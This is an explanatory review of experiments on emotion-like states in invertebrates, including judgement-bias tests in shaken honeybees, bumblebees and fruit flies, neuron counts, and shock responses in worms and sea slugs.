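Comparing shaking with something exciting but pleasant would be more informative. If any exciting event steepens the curve, arousal is probably sharpening discrimination, but if only unpleasant events do, the case for a negative state becomes much stronger.

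Whichever explanation is right, the effect of the shaking carried over to the odours. This is better evidence of generalization, in Anderson and Adolphs's sense, than the flies' delayed return to food, because the bees had no chance to associate the odours with the shaking. The state's valence is less certain, since a bee could be highly aroused without being in a negative state. The experiment doesn't test scalability, because the shaking always lasted 60 seconds.

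### Hexanol or punishment?

The 1:9 mixture was the rewarded odour for every bee. Experimenters usually counterbalance such cues, which here would have meant training half the bees the other way round. Bateson and colleagues used a single arrangement because it was simpler to run and left less room for mistakes. They added that bees learn both mixtures equally well, that the two chemicals have similar effects on the neurons in a bee's antennae, and that they had no reason to expect stress to turn bees against one of them.

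These reasons are sensible, but they leave open the possibility that shaking changes how bees respond to the odours themselves. Equal learning shows only that undisturbed bees treat the mixtures alike. The share of hexanol rose from a tenth in the rewarded odour to nine-tenths in the punished one. If shaking made bees dislike hexanol or smell it less well, their responses would fall most at the punished odour and least at the rewarded one, as they did. There is no particular reason to believe that shaking has this effect, but reversing the odours for half of the bees would have ruled out this explanation.

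### Chemicals in the bees' blood

To check that the shaking had a physical effect, the researchers took blood from other bees about five minutes after shaking, when the trained bees would have been starting their tests. They compared 12 samples from undisturbed bees with 13 from shaken ones, each pooled from several bees. Dopamine fell by about half, octopamine by over a quarter and serotonin by about two-thirds. A fourth chemical, tyramine, did not change significantly, so dilution of the blood alone does not explain the other drops.

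The drop in these chemicals confirms that the bees reacted physically to the shaking. It is much weaker evidence about what caused their choices, because the researchers measured chemistry and behaviour in different bees and did not try to reverse either. In crayfish, by contrast, blocking serotonin receptors prevented the avoidance of light. Researchers could run an equivalent test in bees by restoring one chemical at a time after shaking and checking whether the response to the punished odour recovered.

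The chemical changes don't point clearly towards pessimism either. Octopamine signals reward when bees learn, so less of it might make a bee less eager for sugar, yet shaken bees responded to the rewarded odour as often as before. Dopamine signals punishment, so a drop might weaken the threat of quinine, but the bees responded less to the odour that predicted it. The blood measurements therefore add little support to the pessimistic interpretation, though they don't refute it, because these chemicals may do something different once learning is over and blood levels may not reflect those in the brain.

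### If dogs, why not bees?

Researchers take a pessimistic bias in a dog or a rat as a sign that the animal is anxious. Shaken bees show a pessimistic bias too, so Bateson and colleagues wrote that it is "logically inconsistent" to accept the conclusion for dogs and rats and deny it for bees. Their argument was conditional, and they did not claim that bees have feelings. In the press release *For stressed bees, the glass is half empty* (2011), the team said that on what they could measure, a shaken bee was "no less 'anxious' than a lonely dog or a rat in a barren cage".

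The argument doesn't by itself show that bees are anxious, because someone can consistently doubt that any of the three animals is. Scientific American's *Do Bees Have Feelings?* described the choice as between counting bees as anxious and concluding that a dog's pessimism implies nothing about its feelings. It suggested that dog owners would not find the choice difficult. But most dog owners believed their dogs had feelings before anyone ran the test, for reasons that have little to do with it.

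The article also moves from an anxiety-like state to feelings, which the experiment did not address. A post about the bees from Oxford's Uehiro Centre raises the question of why an anxiety-like state should come with feelings. A critic can reasonably call the test inconclusive about feelings in every species. Perry and Baciadonna (2017), in *Studying emotion in invertebrates*, know of no direct evidence of subjective feelings in any animal, although they assume that many animals, including invertebrates, have some basic form of experience. Doubt about feelings does not weaken the claim about emotion-like states.

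A critic may instead accept the test for dogs and give it less weight for bees, because dogs are much more closely related to people. This can be consistent, because the same evidence can lead to different conclusions when the starting probabilities differ. Suppose a pessimistic result is four times as likely from an animal in an anxiety-like state as from one that isn't. If the critic initially thought a dog had a 50 per cent chance of being in such a state, a pessimistic result should raise that to 80 per cent. If the critic gave a bee a 10 per cent chance, the same result should raise that to about 31 per cent.

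The critic still has to justify starting with such a low estimate for bees. Their distant relation to people is a fair reason if the question is whether bees feel as people do, but a weaker one if it is whether an internal state changes their behaviour as an emotion does, because different nervous systems could produce such a state in different ways. Bateson's team expected to find the same bias in any animal that has to adjust its behaviour to danger. If they are right, the low estimate looks unjustified, but the bias also becomes a less demanding test for emotion, since very simple animals adjust to danger.

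Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017), in *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, recommended speaking of motivation and arousal until better experiments justify the language of emotion. They wrote mainly about bumblebees but also mentioned the shaken honeybees. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, object that motivation is also a mental state, so using that word does not give a simpler explanation. They have a point, but motivation includes hunger, which Adolphs excludes from the emotions. To count as emotion-like, the bees' state would have to do something that ordinary motivation does not.

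The best reply to the consistency argument, however, is that the bees and the rats behaved differently. Rats from unpredictable housing responded more slowly near the food tone, while their responses near the noise tone did not measurably change. Their curve became flatter, while the bees' curve became steeper. Sharper discrimination could explain the bees' behaviour but not the rats', because the rats were distinguishing less between the tones. Someone can therefore accept the rat result and doubt the bee result because of how the animals behaved, not because bees are insects.

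Bateson's team could answer that pessimism can take more than one form. In the formula above, lowering the value of the reward reduces responses most at the rewarded end, as in the rats, while increasing the harm from punishment reduces them most at the punished end, as in the bees. Harding and her colleagues interpreted their result as a weaker expectation of good things, and noted that rats that already rarely pressed for the noise tone could hardly press less. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the test easier to pass, because both steeper and flatter curves would count as pessimism. Researchers would therefore need to predict which one a given stress will cause before they run the experiment.

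In *Housing conditions affect rat responses to two types of ambiguity*, Parker, Paul and colleagues (2014) again kept some rats in unpredictable housing, but this time the rats in ordinary housing made the more pessimistic choices. Those rats also behaved more anxiously in an open arena and an elevated plus-maze. The judgement-bias results therefore matched the other two measures of anxiety, and the mistake was probably to assume that unpredictable housing always makes rats feel worse.

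The researchers could discover this only because they had other tests of anxiety for comparison. In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) identify a further weakness, which affects tests on many species. When an animal can only respond or hold back, holding back may reflect lower motivation or wandering attention instead of an expectation of a bad outcome. They and others have redesigned the test for bumblebees and fruit flies, in some cases so that the insect chooses between two responses. The 2011 experiment had neither a choice between responses nor a second behavioural measure of anxiety, so nothing else in it would have revealed whether the shaking had excited the bees without putting them in a negative state.

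## Repeats and redesigns of the ambiguity test in bees and flies

A second laboratory has found that shaken honeybees hold back from ambiguous odours, and shaken bumblebees have made pessimistic choices in a test where they cannot hold back. The newer experiments largely rule out the idea that stressed bees are just less keen to feed, but they do less to rule out the idea that stress changes how an insect sorts similar odours or colours.

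### A stricter repeat with honeybees

Schlüns and colleagues in Osnabrück, Germany, published their repeat in 2017. They used the same two chemicals as Bateson and colleagues but trained the bees more thoroughly. Each bee had 16 trials instead of 12, smelled the pure chemicals instead of mixtures, and got strong salt water as the punishment. Only bees that had tasted the salt at least once and then responded correctly in the last four trials went on to the test. Of 482 bees, 161 qualified. These bees had clearly learned what the punished odour meant, unlike some of the bees in the 2011 study.

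The researchers shook 39 of the 161 bees for a minute and left 79 undisturbed. Each bee then smelled only one of three mixtures, so an earlier mixture could not affect its response. Overall, shaken bees extended the proboscis less often (p = 0.032). The difference was clearest for the mixture closest to the punished odour, but only 14 shaken bees smelled that mixture, and the difference was not significant for that mixture alone (p = 0.082).

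The repeat therefore supports the original finding, though not strongly, and it doesn't show why shaking has this effect. Shaking no longer changed the response to the punished odour, but these bees had already learned to ignore that odour, so their response could hardly fall further. Sharper discrimination could therefore explain the result, as it could in 2011.

As a check that the 2011 experiment lacked, Schlüns and colleagues also reversed the odours for some of the bees. The bees learned the pure odours equally well either way. But when hexanol was paired with sugar, more than 80 per cent of them responded to any mixture that contained it, even one that was mostly the punished odour. This part of the test used only 40 bees, but the effect was large enough for the researchers to abandon the reversed arrangement. They suggested that bees already like hexanol because it occurs in the scent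 of roses, strawberries and clover, while the other chemical, octanone, is known only from orchids that offer no nectar.

The two chemicals are evidently not interchangeable when mixed, so neither honeybee experiment can rule out that shaking changes how bees respond to hexanol itself.

The Osnabrück group mainly wanted to know whether a common treatment for *Varroa* mites makes bees pessimistic. Beekeepers kill the mites by letting formic acid evaporate inside the hive. Bees avoid the evaporators and buzz more loudly, and an overdose can drive a whole colony out. Yet 43 bees from a treated hive showed no bias (p = 0.537). In another experiment, different bees spent a night in a box with a higher concentration of the acid. Of these, 46 per cent responded to an equal mixture of the odours, compared with 52 per cent of untreated bees.

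If formic acid has no effect, the test does not detect pessimism after every unpleasant experience, which would make a positive result more informative. But the overnight comparison involved only 28 treated and 31 untreated bees, too few to rule out a true fall of up to about 30 percentage points. The researchers also shook bees minutes before the test, but took bees out of the treated hive the previous afternoon, so a state that lasts for an hour would have ended before the treated bees' test.

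### Shaken flies in a T-maze

Both honeybee experiments used a go/no-go task, in which the animal either responds or holds back. In *Age and attitude*, Kuszewska, Żmuda and Gajda (2025) used the same type of task to test honeybees whose lives they had shortened with carbon dioxide, a puncture wound or a gut parasite. Hunger or weakness could also change how readily such bees respond.

Deakin, Mendl and colleagues (2018), in *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila*, instead gave fruit flies a choice of two tubes to walk into. They trained the flies one vial at a time, pairing one odour with electric shocks for a minute and another with sugar for a minute. They then shook half of the vials for a minute. In the test, one tube carried plain air and the other carried the sugar odour, the shock odour or an equal blend of the two.

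The experiment used 15 shaken and 15 undisturbed vials, and the flies in each vial took only one of the three tests. The researchers counted each vial as a single data point, which is right because flies in a group may follow one another. But this left only about five shaken and five undisturbed vials for each comparison.

Shaken flies were 19 percentage points less likely than undisturbed flies to choose the blend over air (p = 0.025). Inactivity does not explain the difference, because almost the same proportion of shaken and undisturbed flies left the starting compartment when the blend was available. Shaken flies were also 16 points less likely to choose the sugar odour, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.060).

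For the shock odour the difference was 10 points, well short of significance. The published statistics imply that it went the other way, with shaken flies choosing the shock odour slightly more often, so shaking didn't simply put the flies off odours in general. Their responses to the two trained odours also became more alike, whereas those of the 2011 honeybees became less alike. Sharper discrimination, the main alternative explanation for the bees, therefore doesn't explain the flies' results.

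Partial forgetting might explain the shaken flies' responses. A fly that had lost some of its training would be less attracted to the sugar odour and less repelled by the shock odour. It would also be less attracted to the blend, because the flies evidently perceived the blend as similar to the sugar odour and approached the two about equally often. Deakin and colleagues replied that shaken flies still chose the sugar odour more than untrained flies did, so they had not forgotten everything, and that the shaking was gentler than the kind that injures flies' brains. Neither point rules out partial forgetting. Giving shaken flies a choice between the two trained odours would test for it, because forgetful flies should choose the shock odour more often.

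### A drop of sugar before the test

If a bad experience makes insects pessimistic, a good one should make them optimistic. In 2016, Solvi and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London trained 24 bumblebees to enter a cylinder under a placard of one colour, where they found sugar solution, and to stay out of a cylinder under a placard of another colour, which held only water. Before the test, half of the bees got an unexpected droplet of stronger sugar solution on their way into the arena. The droplet filled less than a twentieth of the stomach, so it can't have made much difference to their hunger. When the placard had a colour and position between those used in training, these bees entered the cylinder sooner than the others. Their responses to the trained colours did not change.

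The droplet also affected a different behaviour. The researchers trained another 35 bumblebees to use a feeder, then trapped each under a soft sponge for three seconds, much as a crab spider might seize it at a flower. Bees that had drunk the droplet beforehand returned to foraging sooner after their release. The droplet's effect on two different behaviours is evidence of generalization in Anderson and Adolphs's sense.

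Solvi and colleagues then looked for the chemical behind the sugar's effects. Fluphenazine, which blocks dopamine receptors, removed the sugar's effect on both recovery from the trap and response to the intermediate placard. It didn't slow trapped bees that had received no sugar, so it had not simply made the bees sluggish. Drugs meant to block octopamine and serotonin didn't change the sugar's effects.

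Baracchi and colleagues objected that a forager that has just found rich sugar is more motivated to forage. A more motivated bee will hurry to anything that looks like a flower and resume foraging sooner after a fright, without being in anything like a good mood. The droplet had warmed the bees' thoraxes, as happens in bees eager to forage. Solvi and colleagues had found no difference in flight speed, but Baracchi and colleagues thought the arena was too small to reveal one. At its usual four or five metres a second, a bumblebee would cross 61 cm in about a seventh of a second.

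They also doubted the chemistry, because octopamine, not dopamine, usually signals reward in bees. The supposed octopamine blocker, mianserin, mainly blocks serotonin receptors, so its failure to change the bees' behaviour is weak evidence about whether octopamine was involved.

Solvi and colleagues had already run one test that bears on the main objection, though Baracchi and colleagues do not discuss it. They trained 24 bees to find sugar under a blue placard and then offered them new placards that did not lie between a good colour and a bad one. Bees that had drunk the droplet approached these no sooner, and made no more choices, than bees that hadn't. If the droplet made bees keener in general, they should have been quicker here too. This reasonably answers the objection for the intermediate placard, though with 12 bees in each group the test could have missed a moderate difference. It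 does not answer the objection for the trap result, because greater keenness to forage would produce the same result. The dopamine blocker does not help separate the two explanations either, since dopamine also affects how strongly insects want food.

### Peak shift

Strang and Muth proposed that optimism in bees comes from a change in their generalization gradients. Their argument uses an effect called peak shift. Suppose a bee learns that turquoise flowers contain sugar and green ones contain only water. It may then prefer a slightly bluer flower to a turquoise one, even though it has never found anything in a flower of that colour. The bluer flower closely resembles turquoise and looks less like green than turquoise does.

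A standard explanation is that the bee has learned an attraction that spreads out from turquoise and an avoidance that spreads out from green, and that its behaviour depends on the difference between them. With invented numbers:

| | Bluer than turquoise | Turquoise (sugar) | Between turquoise and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Avoidance that spreads widely | 10 | 30 | 60 |
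| Difference | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Avoidance that spreads less | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Difference | 90 | 90 | 60 |

When the avoidance spreads widely, the bee likes the bluer flower best. If the avoidance then spreads less, the preference for the bluer flower disappears and the in-between colour gains the most. An experimenter who offered only turquoise, green and the colour between them would see what looks like optimism.

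Strang and Muth therefore offered bumblebees colours from beyond the usual range. They used six, labelled here A to F in order, and trained the bees to find sugar at C and only water at F. Half of the bees then got a droplet of strong sugar solution. The researchers released each bee among 24 artificial flowers, four of each colour, and counted its first 20 visits. The 15 bees that had drunk the droplet made an average of 1.6 more visits to D, between C and F, than the 16 that hadn't (p = 0.041). They also made 1.5 fewer visits to B, on the other side of C (p = 0.058). Strang and Muth concluded that the sugar had weakened the bees' peak shift, probably by narrowing the range of colours around F that they avoided.

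To test this, the researchers removed the peak shift in two further experiments with 32 bees each. In one, the bees never encountered an unrewarded colour, so they had no avoidance to narrow. In the other, the training colours were closer together, which made the bees keep mostly to the rewarded colour. The droplet made no detectable difference in either experiment.

These results are weaker evidence for the peak-shift account than they appear. Because the researchers counted 20 visits per bee, more visits to one colour meant fewer to others. On average, the bees that had drunk the droplet made about three more visits to D, E and F and about three fewer to A, B and C. A bee that had only become more hopeful about the colours near F would produce the same pattern, including the drop in visits to B.

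The follow-up experiments have a similar problem, because optimism should vanish in both whether it comes from peak shift or from a change in what the bees expect. In one, the bees have never met an unrewarded colour, so they have no reason to see any colour as between good and bad. In the other, they have learned to tell two close colours apart very well, so they may not find the colour between them ambiguous.

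Strang and Muth also thought their results counted against Baracchi's objection, because a keener forager should have made more visits to B. The limit of 20 visits weakens this argument too, since a bee that is keener on every colour can't visit all of them more often. Their better evidence is that the droplet didn't make bees start visiting flowers sooner in any of the three experiments.

The general warning about gradients still holds. Hungry pigeons respond to a wider range of colours than well-fed ones, and Strang and Muth suggest that a similar effect could explain some puzzling results in other animals. In separate judgement-bias tests, underfed sheep looked optimistic, although hunger probably doesn't improve their mood, and dogs that had just eaten looked pessimistic.

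An emotion-like state could affect choices by changing an insect's gradient, so a changed gradient does not rule out such a state. Strang and Muth allow that an animal's emotional state may alter its gradients. Their argument mainly challenges the claim that the insect has come to expect something better or worse.

### Two chambers and no way to hold back

Procenko and colleagues designed their experiment so that a bumblebee had to show which of two rewards it expected. A screen at the end of the arena turned blue or green, and the bee could enter a small chamber on the left or the right. For one bee, blue might mean a 50 per cent sugar solution on the left and water on the right, while green meant a 30 per cent solution on the right and water on the left. The researchers varied the colours and sides between bees, so a liking for blue or for the left could not explain the result. In the test,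 the screen showed the two trained colours and three colours between them, and both chambers held water.

Of the 48 bees that learned the task, 16 spent a minute on a shaker before each test colour, 16 were trapped under a sponge for three seconds, and 16 were left undisturbed. Every bee chose a chamber in every test and chose correctly for the two trained colours. For the colours in between, shaken bees (p < 0.01) and trapped bees (p = 0.026) chose the high-reward chamber less often than undisturbed bees did. The experimenter knew which treatment each bee had received, but recording which chamber a bee enters requires little judgement.

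Lower motivation can't easily explain this, because a bee that had lost interest in sugar would have stayed out of both chambers. The researchers also timed 36 other bees drinking the stronger solution, and neither shaking nor trapping changed their speed. The bees' perfect score on the trained colours makes confusion or forgetting unlikely, so the experiment avoids the problem with the shaken flies.

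To describe the shift, Procenko and colleagues used signal detection theory, which treats a choice as a comparison between a noisy impression and a dividing line. They numbered the colours from 1 (high reward) to 5 (low reward). If *C* is the number of the colour, *B* the bee's dividing line and *σ* the amount of noise, the chance that it picks the high-reward chamber is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*B* − *C*)/*σ*]).

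If bees became better or worse at telling colours apart, *σ* would change and the curve would become steeper or flatter, whereas a change in what they expect would alter *B* and shift the curve sideways. The noise, *σ*, was about 0.56 in all three groups, but the dividing line, *B*, was 3.38 in undisturbed bees, 2.55 in shaken bees and 2.68 in trapped ones. With these values, the chance of choosing the high-reward chamber for the middle colour is 66 per cent without stress, 31 per cent after shaking and 36 per cent after trapping.

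The researchers then asked what a bee would have to believe for its dividing line to bring in as much sugar as possible. Undisturbed bees behaved as though they gave the high reward 3.6 times the weight of the low one. This fits if they knew the two rewards were equally common and valued the stronger solution 3.6 times as much, relative to water. Shaken bees behaved as though they gave the low reward 4.6 times the weight of the high one. If they still valued the stronger solution 3.6 times as much, they must have been acting as though the low reward were 3.6 × 4.6, or about 17, times as likely. They would then have been treating the chance of a high reward as about 6 per cent, although it had been 50 per cent in training.

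The size of the change surprised Procenko and colleagues, and it is hard to believe that a minute of shaking erases the learning from dozens of training trials. If stress had made the two solutions equally attractive, the implied chance would be 18 per cent, still very low. They suggest that the in-between colours may have been noisier than the trained ones, in which case a smaller change in expectation would be enough.

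The bees may also have come to prefer the weaker solution. The researchers dismissed this as implausible, and it probably is, but a more dilute solution is quicker to drink, and a bee that has just escaped a predator might want to leave quickly. The bees' perfect score on the trained colours would not reveal this preference, because the wrong chamber held only water in those trials. Giving bees a direct choice between the two solutions after shaking would show whether they prefer the weaker one.

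### Does an active choice answer the peak-shift argument?

An active choice rules out some changes in the bees' gradients, but not all. If shaking narrowed every gradient, the bee's associations with blue and with green would both weaken at the middle colour, and the bee would not favour either chamber. But shaking might narrow only the gradient around the high-reward colour. The middle colour would then remind the bee more of the low reward than of the high one, and the bee would go to the low-reward chamber without having become more pessimistic.

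Adding colours outside the range of the two trained ones, as Strang and Muth did, would help to separate these explanations. A colour beyond the high-reward colour looks even less like the low-reward one. A bee that has only lowered its expectations should still go to the high-reward chamber when it sees that colour, while a bee with a narrowed gradient should choose less reliably.

Procenko and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model, which uses both the bees' choices and how long they took to choose. In this model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches the threshold for one of the two chambers. In studies of people, researchers often represent a prior expectation as a head start towards one threshold. In the best-fitting model, all three groups of bees had the same small head start towards the high reward, but undisturbed bees took the middle colour as weak evidence for the high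 reward, while stressed bees took it as weak evidence for the low one.

This is closer to a change in how bees classify the colour than to a general lowering of expectations, so it fits the gradient account at least as well as the pessimistic one. But the evidence is weak. The researchers acknowledge that, with only 16 choices for each colour in each group, the model predicted the bees' timing poorly.

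Trapped bees chose faster than undisturbed bees, but their choices were more pessimistic. The 2016 experiment counted a faster approach as a sign of optimism, so the trapped bees would have looked optimistic by that measure. Speed alone is evidently a poor guide to whether a bee's state is positive or negative. This strengthens Baracchi's objection to the 2016 result, although the bees' choices of chamber weaken the same objection to the evidence of pessimism.

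### Can one bee's state spread to another?

In the most recent major experiment, which combined both kinds of test, Romero-González and colleagues (2025, *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees*) reported that a bee that had just drunk unexpected sugar could make another bee optimistic. Mike Mendl, who helped invent the judgement-bias test, describes the design in a commentary, *Shared feelings?* (2026). The researchers trained bumblebees on arrays of eight flowers, all blue or all green, with sugar in one colour and water in the other. Before the test, each bee spent 30 seconds in the entrance tunnel with another bee that either had or hadn't just had a drop of sugar. Bees that met a rewarded partner visited flowers of a colour between blue and green sooner than bees that met an unrewarded one, and as quickly as bees that had drunk the sugar themselves. Each group contained 24 bees.

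Since speed is ambiguous, the researchers also tested bees in a T-shaped maze with a stronger reward in one arm and a weaker one in the other, much as Procenko and colleagues had done. This time each group contained 48 bees. The researchers seem to have used the maze to test whether the state itself spreads between bees, which makes the claim considerably stronger than speed alone would. The groups are labelled "social reward" and "social control" in the published data, and the researchers report in their summary that bees that met a rewarded partner were more likely, as well as quicker, to land on ambiguous flowers. Mendl, however, describes the test as comparing bees that had drunk the sugar with bees that hadn't.

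The bees that met a rewarded partner drank nothing, so the sugar can't have acted directly on their bodies, as Baracchi and colleagues suspected it had in 2016. They also met their partners before reaching the flowers, so they couldn't have copied a partner's choice of flower. Fei Peng, one of the researchers, told New Atlas that the behaviour showed "an affective shift, not arousal or social copying".

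Sight seems to matter. The effect disappeared when the bees met in the dark, where they could still touch and smell each other, and it appeared when they met through a long transparent partition. It did not appear with a short partition, which complicates an explanation based on sight. The researchers think the long partition kept the bees closer together and gave them a better view. Mendl suggests measuring how long the bees spent near each other with each partition.

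In an experiment on ants, an unexpected food reward made the ants more optimistic, but the pheromones that mark food trails or raise the alarm had no effect on their choices. This is consistent with the bumblebee result, since smell alone did not spread the state in bees either.

A simpler explanation for the bumblebees' behavior is that a lively nestmate is a sign of good food nearby. A bee that noticed this would have reason to expect the higher reward and would pick the better arm of the maze without sharing the nestmate's emotional state. The 2016 trap test could help distinguish these explanations. A bee that expects food might still return to the flowers sooner after a fright, but it should not struggle less under the sponge or react less to a sudden puff of air, whereas a positive state that generalizes might have both effects.

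## Comparing nervous systems: how few neurons are enough

A human brain has over 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. If a fly is in an emotion-like state after a threat, then such states require far fewer neurons than a human brain has. The minimum number is much harder to establish, because finding such a state in a fly does not show that a smaller brain could not have one.

### Counting neurons

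Of the three animals, the fly has the best neuron count. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another, in the brain of one adult female. Software traced each cell in electron microscope images, and researchers and volunteers corrected its mistakes. An earlier release of the map had 127,978 neurons, and *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* explains that most of the missing cells were light receptors.

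Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted about 199,000 neurons, roughly 60,000 more than the wiring diagram shows. They stained the brains, ground them up three at a time and counted the neurons' nuclei in samples of the liquid. When they counted the central brain and the optic lobes separately, the total was about 208,000, so the method is off by at least a few per cent. An error of that size is too small to explain the gap. The wiring diagram is probably more accurate for the one fly it covers, because it identifies each neuron. Neither figure includes the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings.

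*Arthropod spatial cognition* puts the number of neurons in a worker honeybee's brain at about 810,000, more than half of them in the optic lobes. *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains* uses an estimate of 960,000.

No comparable neuron count seems to exist for crayfish, and the number changes as the animal grows. According to *Combining Old and New Tricks*, marbled crayfish add neurons throughout their lives. Each smell-detecting hair on their antennae contains about 100 receptor neurons. A juvenile has about ten of these hairs and an adult has several hundred, so these receptors alone increase from about a thousand to tens of thousands. Arthropod brains usually have between 100,000 and a million cells, and a crayfish's brain probably does too.

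Estimates for the mouse brain range from about 70 million neurons to the more than 100 million given in *Connectomes*, and *Insect-Inspired Robots* puts the human brain at 86 billion. Even the highest honeybee estimate is only about a seventieth of the lowest mouse estimate, so the uncertainty about insects hardly matters for this comparison.

### Enough and minimal

Finding an emotion-like state in an animal sets an upper limit on the minimum number of neurons such a state needs. If a fly has one, the minimum is no higher than about 140,000, but it could be 100,000 or 1,000. Finding the state in an animal with fewer neurons would lower the limit. The limit applies only to suitably connected neurons, because 140,000 neurons with different wiring might not produce the state.

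A fly's emotion-like state may also depend on a small part of its brain. Roughly half of a fly's neurons are in its optic lobes, which process vision, and a cluster of only 20 to 30 tachykinin neurons controlled whether flies avoided a black square after air puffs. The cluster could not produce this avoidance alone, because it needs other neurons to detect the puffs, recognise the square and turn the fly around.

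A negative result in a simpler animal is hard to interpret, because the animal may lack the behaviour that the test measures. For example, two-thirds of the honeybees in the Osnabrück repeat never qualified for the judgement-bias test, and nobody concluded that those bees had no emotion-like states. A barnacle cannot walk, so its failure to leave the lit arm of a maze would not show that it lacks such states.

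Researchers can use easier tests for simpler animals, such as measuring whether they move faster after a threat. But an animal is more likely to pass an easier test without having an emotion-like state. If an animal with very few neurons passes, that could mean that the state needs very few neurons, or that animals can pass the test without it.

### Electric shocks in a worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, Tee, Young and colleagues (2023) put worms on a small patch of the bacteria they eat and passed an alternating current through the plate. At 30 volts, the worms sped up from about 0.1 millimetres a second to 0.2–0.3 and left the food.

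After a shock of only five seconds, the worms kept moving fast for about a minute and a half. This is good evidence of persistence, and Tee and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for it. Five seconds of current did not measurably warm the plate, and mutant worms that cannot sense temperature properly still sped up. The response needed a particular calcium channel in the worms' neurons. Mutants with a faulty version of the channel hardly sped up, and giving them a working version only in their muscles didn't help, so the current was not simply making the muscles work faster.

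However, longer shocks did not have longer after-effects. The worms stayed fast for about a minute after shocks of between 30 seconds and two minutes, but for only about 30 seconds after a four-minute shock. During a ten-minute shock, they returned to normal speed after five and a half minutes. Tiredness probably doesn't explain this, because worms given five separate 30-second shocks stayed fast for much longer. Tee and colleagues think the worms' senses may adapt to continuous current.

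The evidence for scalability in worms is mixed. Tee and colleagues compared the after-effects of shocks at 30 and 75 volts. At 75 volts, most worms slowed down during the shock and sped up once it stopped. After 45 seconds of current, they stayed fast for more than two minutes, the longest after-effect in the experiment. The researchers took this as a sign of scalability, but after a full minute at 75 volts the worms did not speed up at all. In crayfish, avoidance of light increased with both the strength and the length of the shocks until it levelled off. Two voltages that produce different kinds of response are not enough to establish a similar relationship in worms.

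The shock's effect on a worm is also somewhat uncertain, because a current passes through the worm's whole body and may directly excite neurons that control crawling, whereas a shadow affects a fly only through its eyes. In *Modulating Behavior in C. elegans Using Electroshock and Antiepileptic Drugs* (Risley, Kelly and colleagues, 2016), worms shocked by a different method became paralysed and twitched before returning to normal movement. In *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues (2026) report that the fast crawling is reliable, but they work in the same laboratory as Tee's team, so this is not an independent repeat.

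### Did the worms ignore food?

Worms normally crawl more slowly on food than off it. After a shock, they were just as fast on a plate covered with bacteria as on one with a small patch, and they did not change speed when they crossed stripes of food. Tee and colleagues concluded that the shock may have a negative valence strong enough to override the attraction of food.

Some strains of worm crawl faster when there is a lot of oxygen, but they still notice food and gather at its edge. Fast crawling therefore doesn't by itself make a worm ignore food. However, the shock might temporarily stop a worm from sensing its bacterial food, in which case it would ignore the food without being in a negative state.

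The worms also showed no preferred direction, which is unsurprising because the current ran across the whole area and left them no safe side, just as flies have none when a shadow covers their arena. Running current through only half the plate would show whether worms avoid the shock or only crawl faster because of it.

Tee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the worms' indifference to food may also count as generalization. This evidence has the same weakness as the flies' interrupted meal, because the food was already there during the shock. A much better test would be to shock worms on one plate and then measure their response to an unfamiliar odour on another.

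Testing a second kind of threat would also help. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes earlier work in which a burst of heat made worms reverse more often afterwards and changed the activity of eight classes of neuron. Worms therefore move differently in response to heat than to electric current. If heated worms also ignored food, that would suggest the two threats lead to a common state.

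### Neuropeptides and the end of the response

To find out what keeps the worms moving fast, Tee and colleagues tested mutants that could not make particular neuromodulators. Worms without dopamine, serotonin or octopamine responded more or less normally. In crayfish, by contrast, blocking serotonin receptors prevented the avoidance of light.

Neuropeptides did affect the response. Worms with a faulty gene for processing them reacted less strongly to 30 volts but stayed fast for much longer after shocks at either voltage. So in normal worms, neuropeptides seem to help end the response. In flies, removing the neuropeptide tachykinin had almost the opposite effect, abolishing the avoidance that followed a threat.

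Tee and colleagues compare their result with the role of neuropeptides in mammalian fear and suggest that the mechanism may be shared. This argument is weak because the mutation disrupts many neuropeptides at once, and neuropeptides influence many behaviours besides fear. More interestingly, the result implies that the worm's nervous system can keep a response going for minutes without normal neuropeptide processing, and the worm seems to need neuropeptides mainly to end the response.

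### Learned defence in sea slugs

The sea slug *Aplysia californica* has about 18,000 neurons. Baciadonna and colleagues describe early experiments from neuroscientist Eric Kandel's laboratory in which sea slugs learned that a neutral stimulus predicted something harmful. The training strengthened several defences, namely drawing in the head and siphon (the tube that expels water), releasing ink and crawling away. The slugs also ate less.

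The slugs' responses are better evidence of a coordinated state than the worms' faster crawling. The slugs defended themselves in several ways and fed less, while a single learned reflex would link the stimulus to only one response. This resembles conditioned fear in mammals. But Baciadonna and colleagues warn that defensive responses alone are not evidence of an emotional state, since many invertebrates show them after this kind of training. The slugs might also have learned a separate link between the stimulus and each response.

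A lasting memory also doesn't show that an emotion-like state persists. The flies, for example, may only have remembered the food patch as dangerous. To test for persistence, researchers would have to present the learned stimulus, remove it, and check whether the slug still defended itself more strongly than usual against a different stimulus.

Sea slugs show a lasting change without any such training. After a shock to the tail, a slug pulls in its siphon more strongly when touched. The effect lasts for minutes after one shock and for days after many, so it looks persistent and scalable. However, much of it comes from serotonin strengthening the connections between the sensory and motor neurons of the reflex itself. A reflex can therefore stay stronger for a long time without a central state that controls other behaviours.

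### Animals without brains and cells without neurons

Hydra and jellyfish have neurons but no brain, yet *Balancing Prediction and Surprise* (Van De Poll and van Swinderen, 2021) includes both among the animals that sleep. Researchers recognise sleep by an animal's stillness, reduced response to stimuli and need to make up for lost rest. An animal that sleeps has at least two levels of arousal, so a broad internal state doesn't require a brain. But sleep, like hunger, reflects the body's needs, and Adolphs's reason for excluding hunger from the emotions would also exclude sleep.

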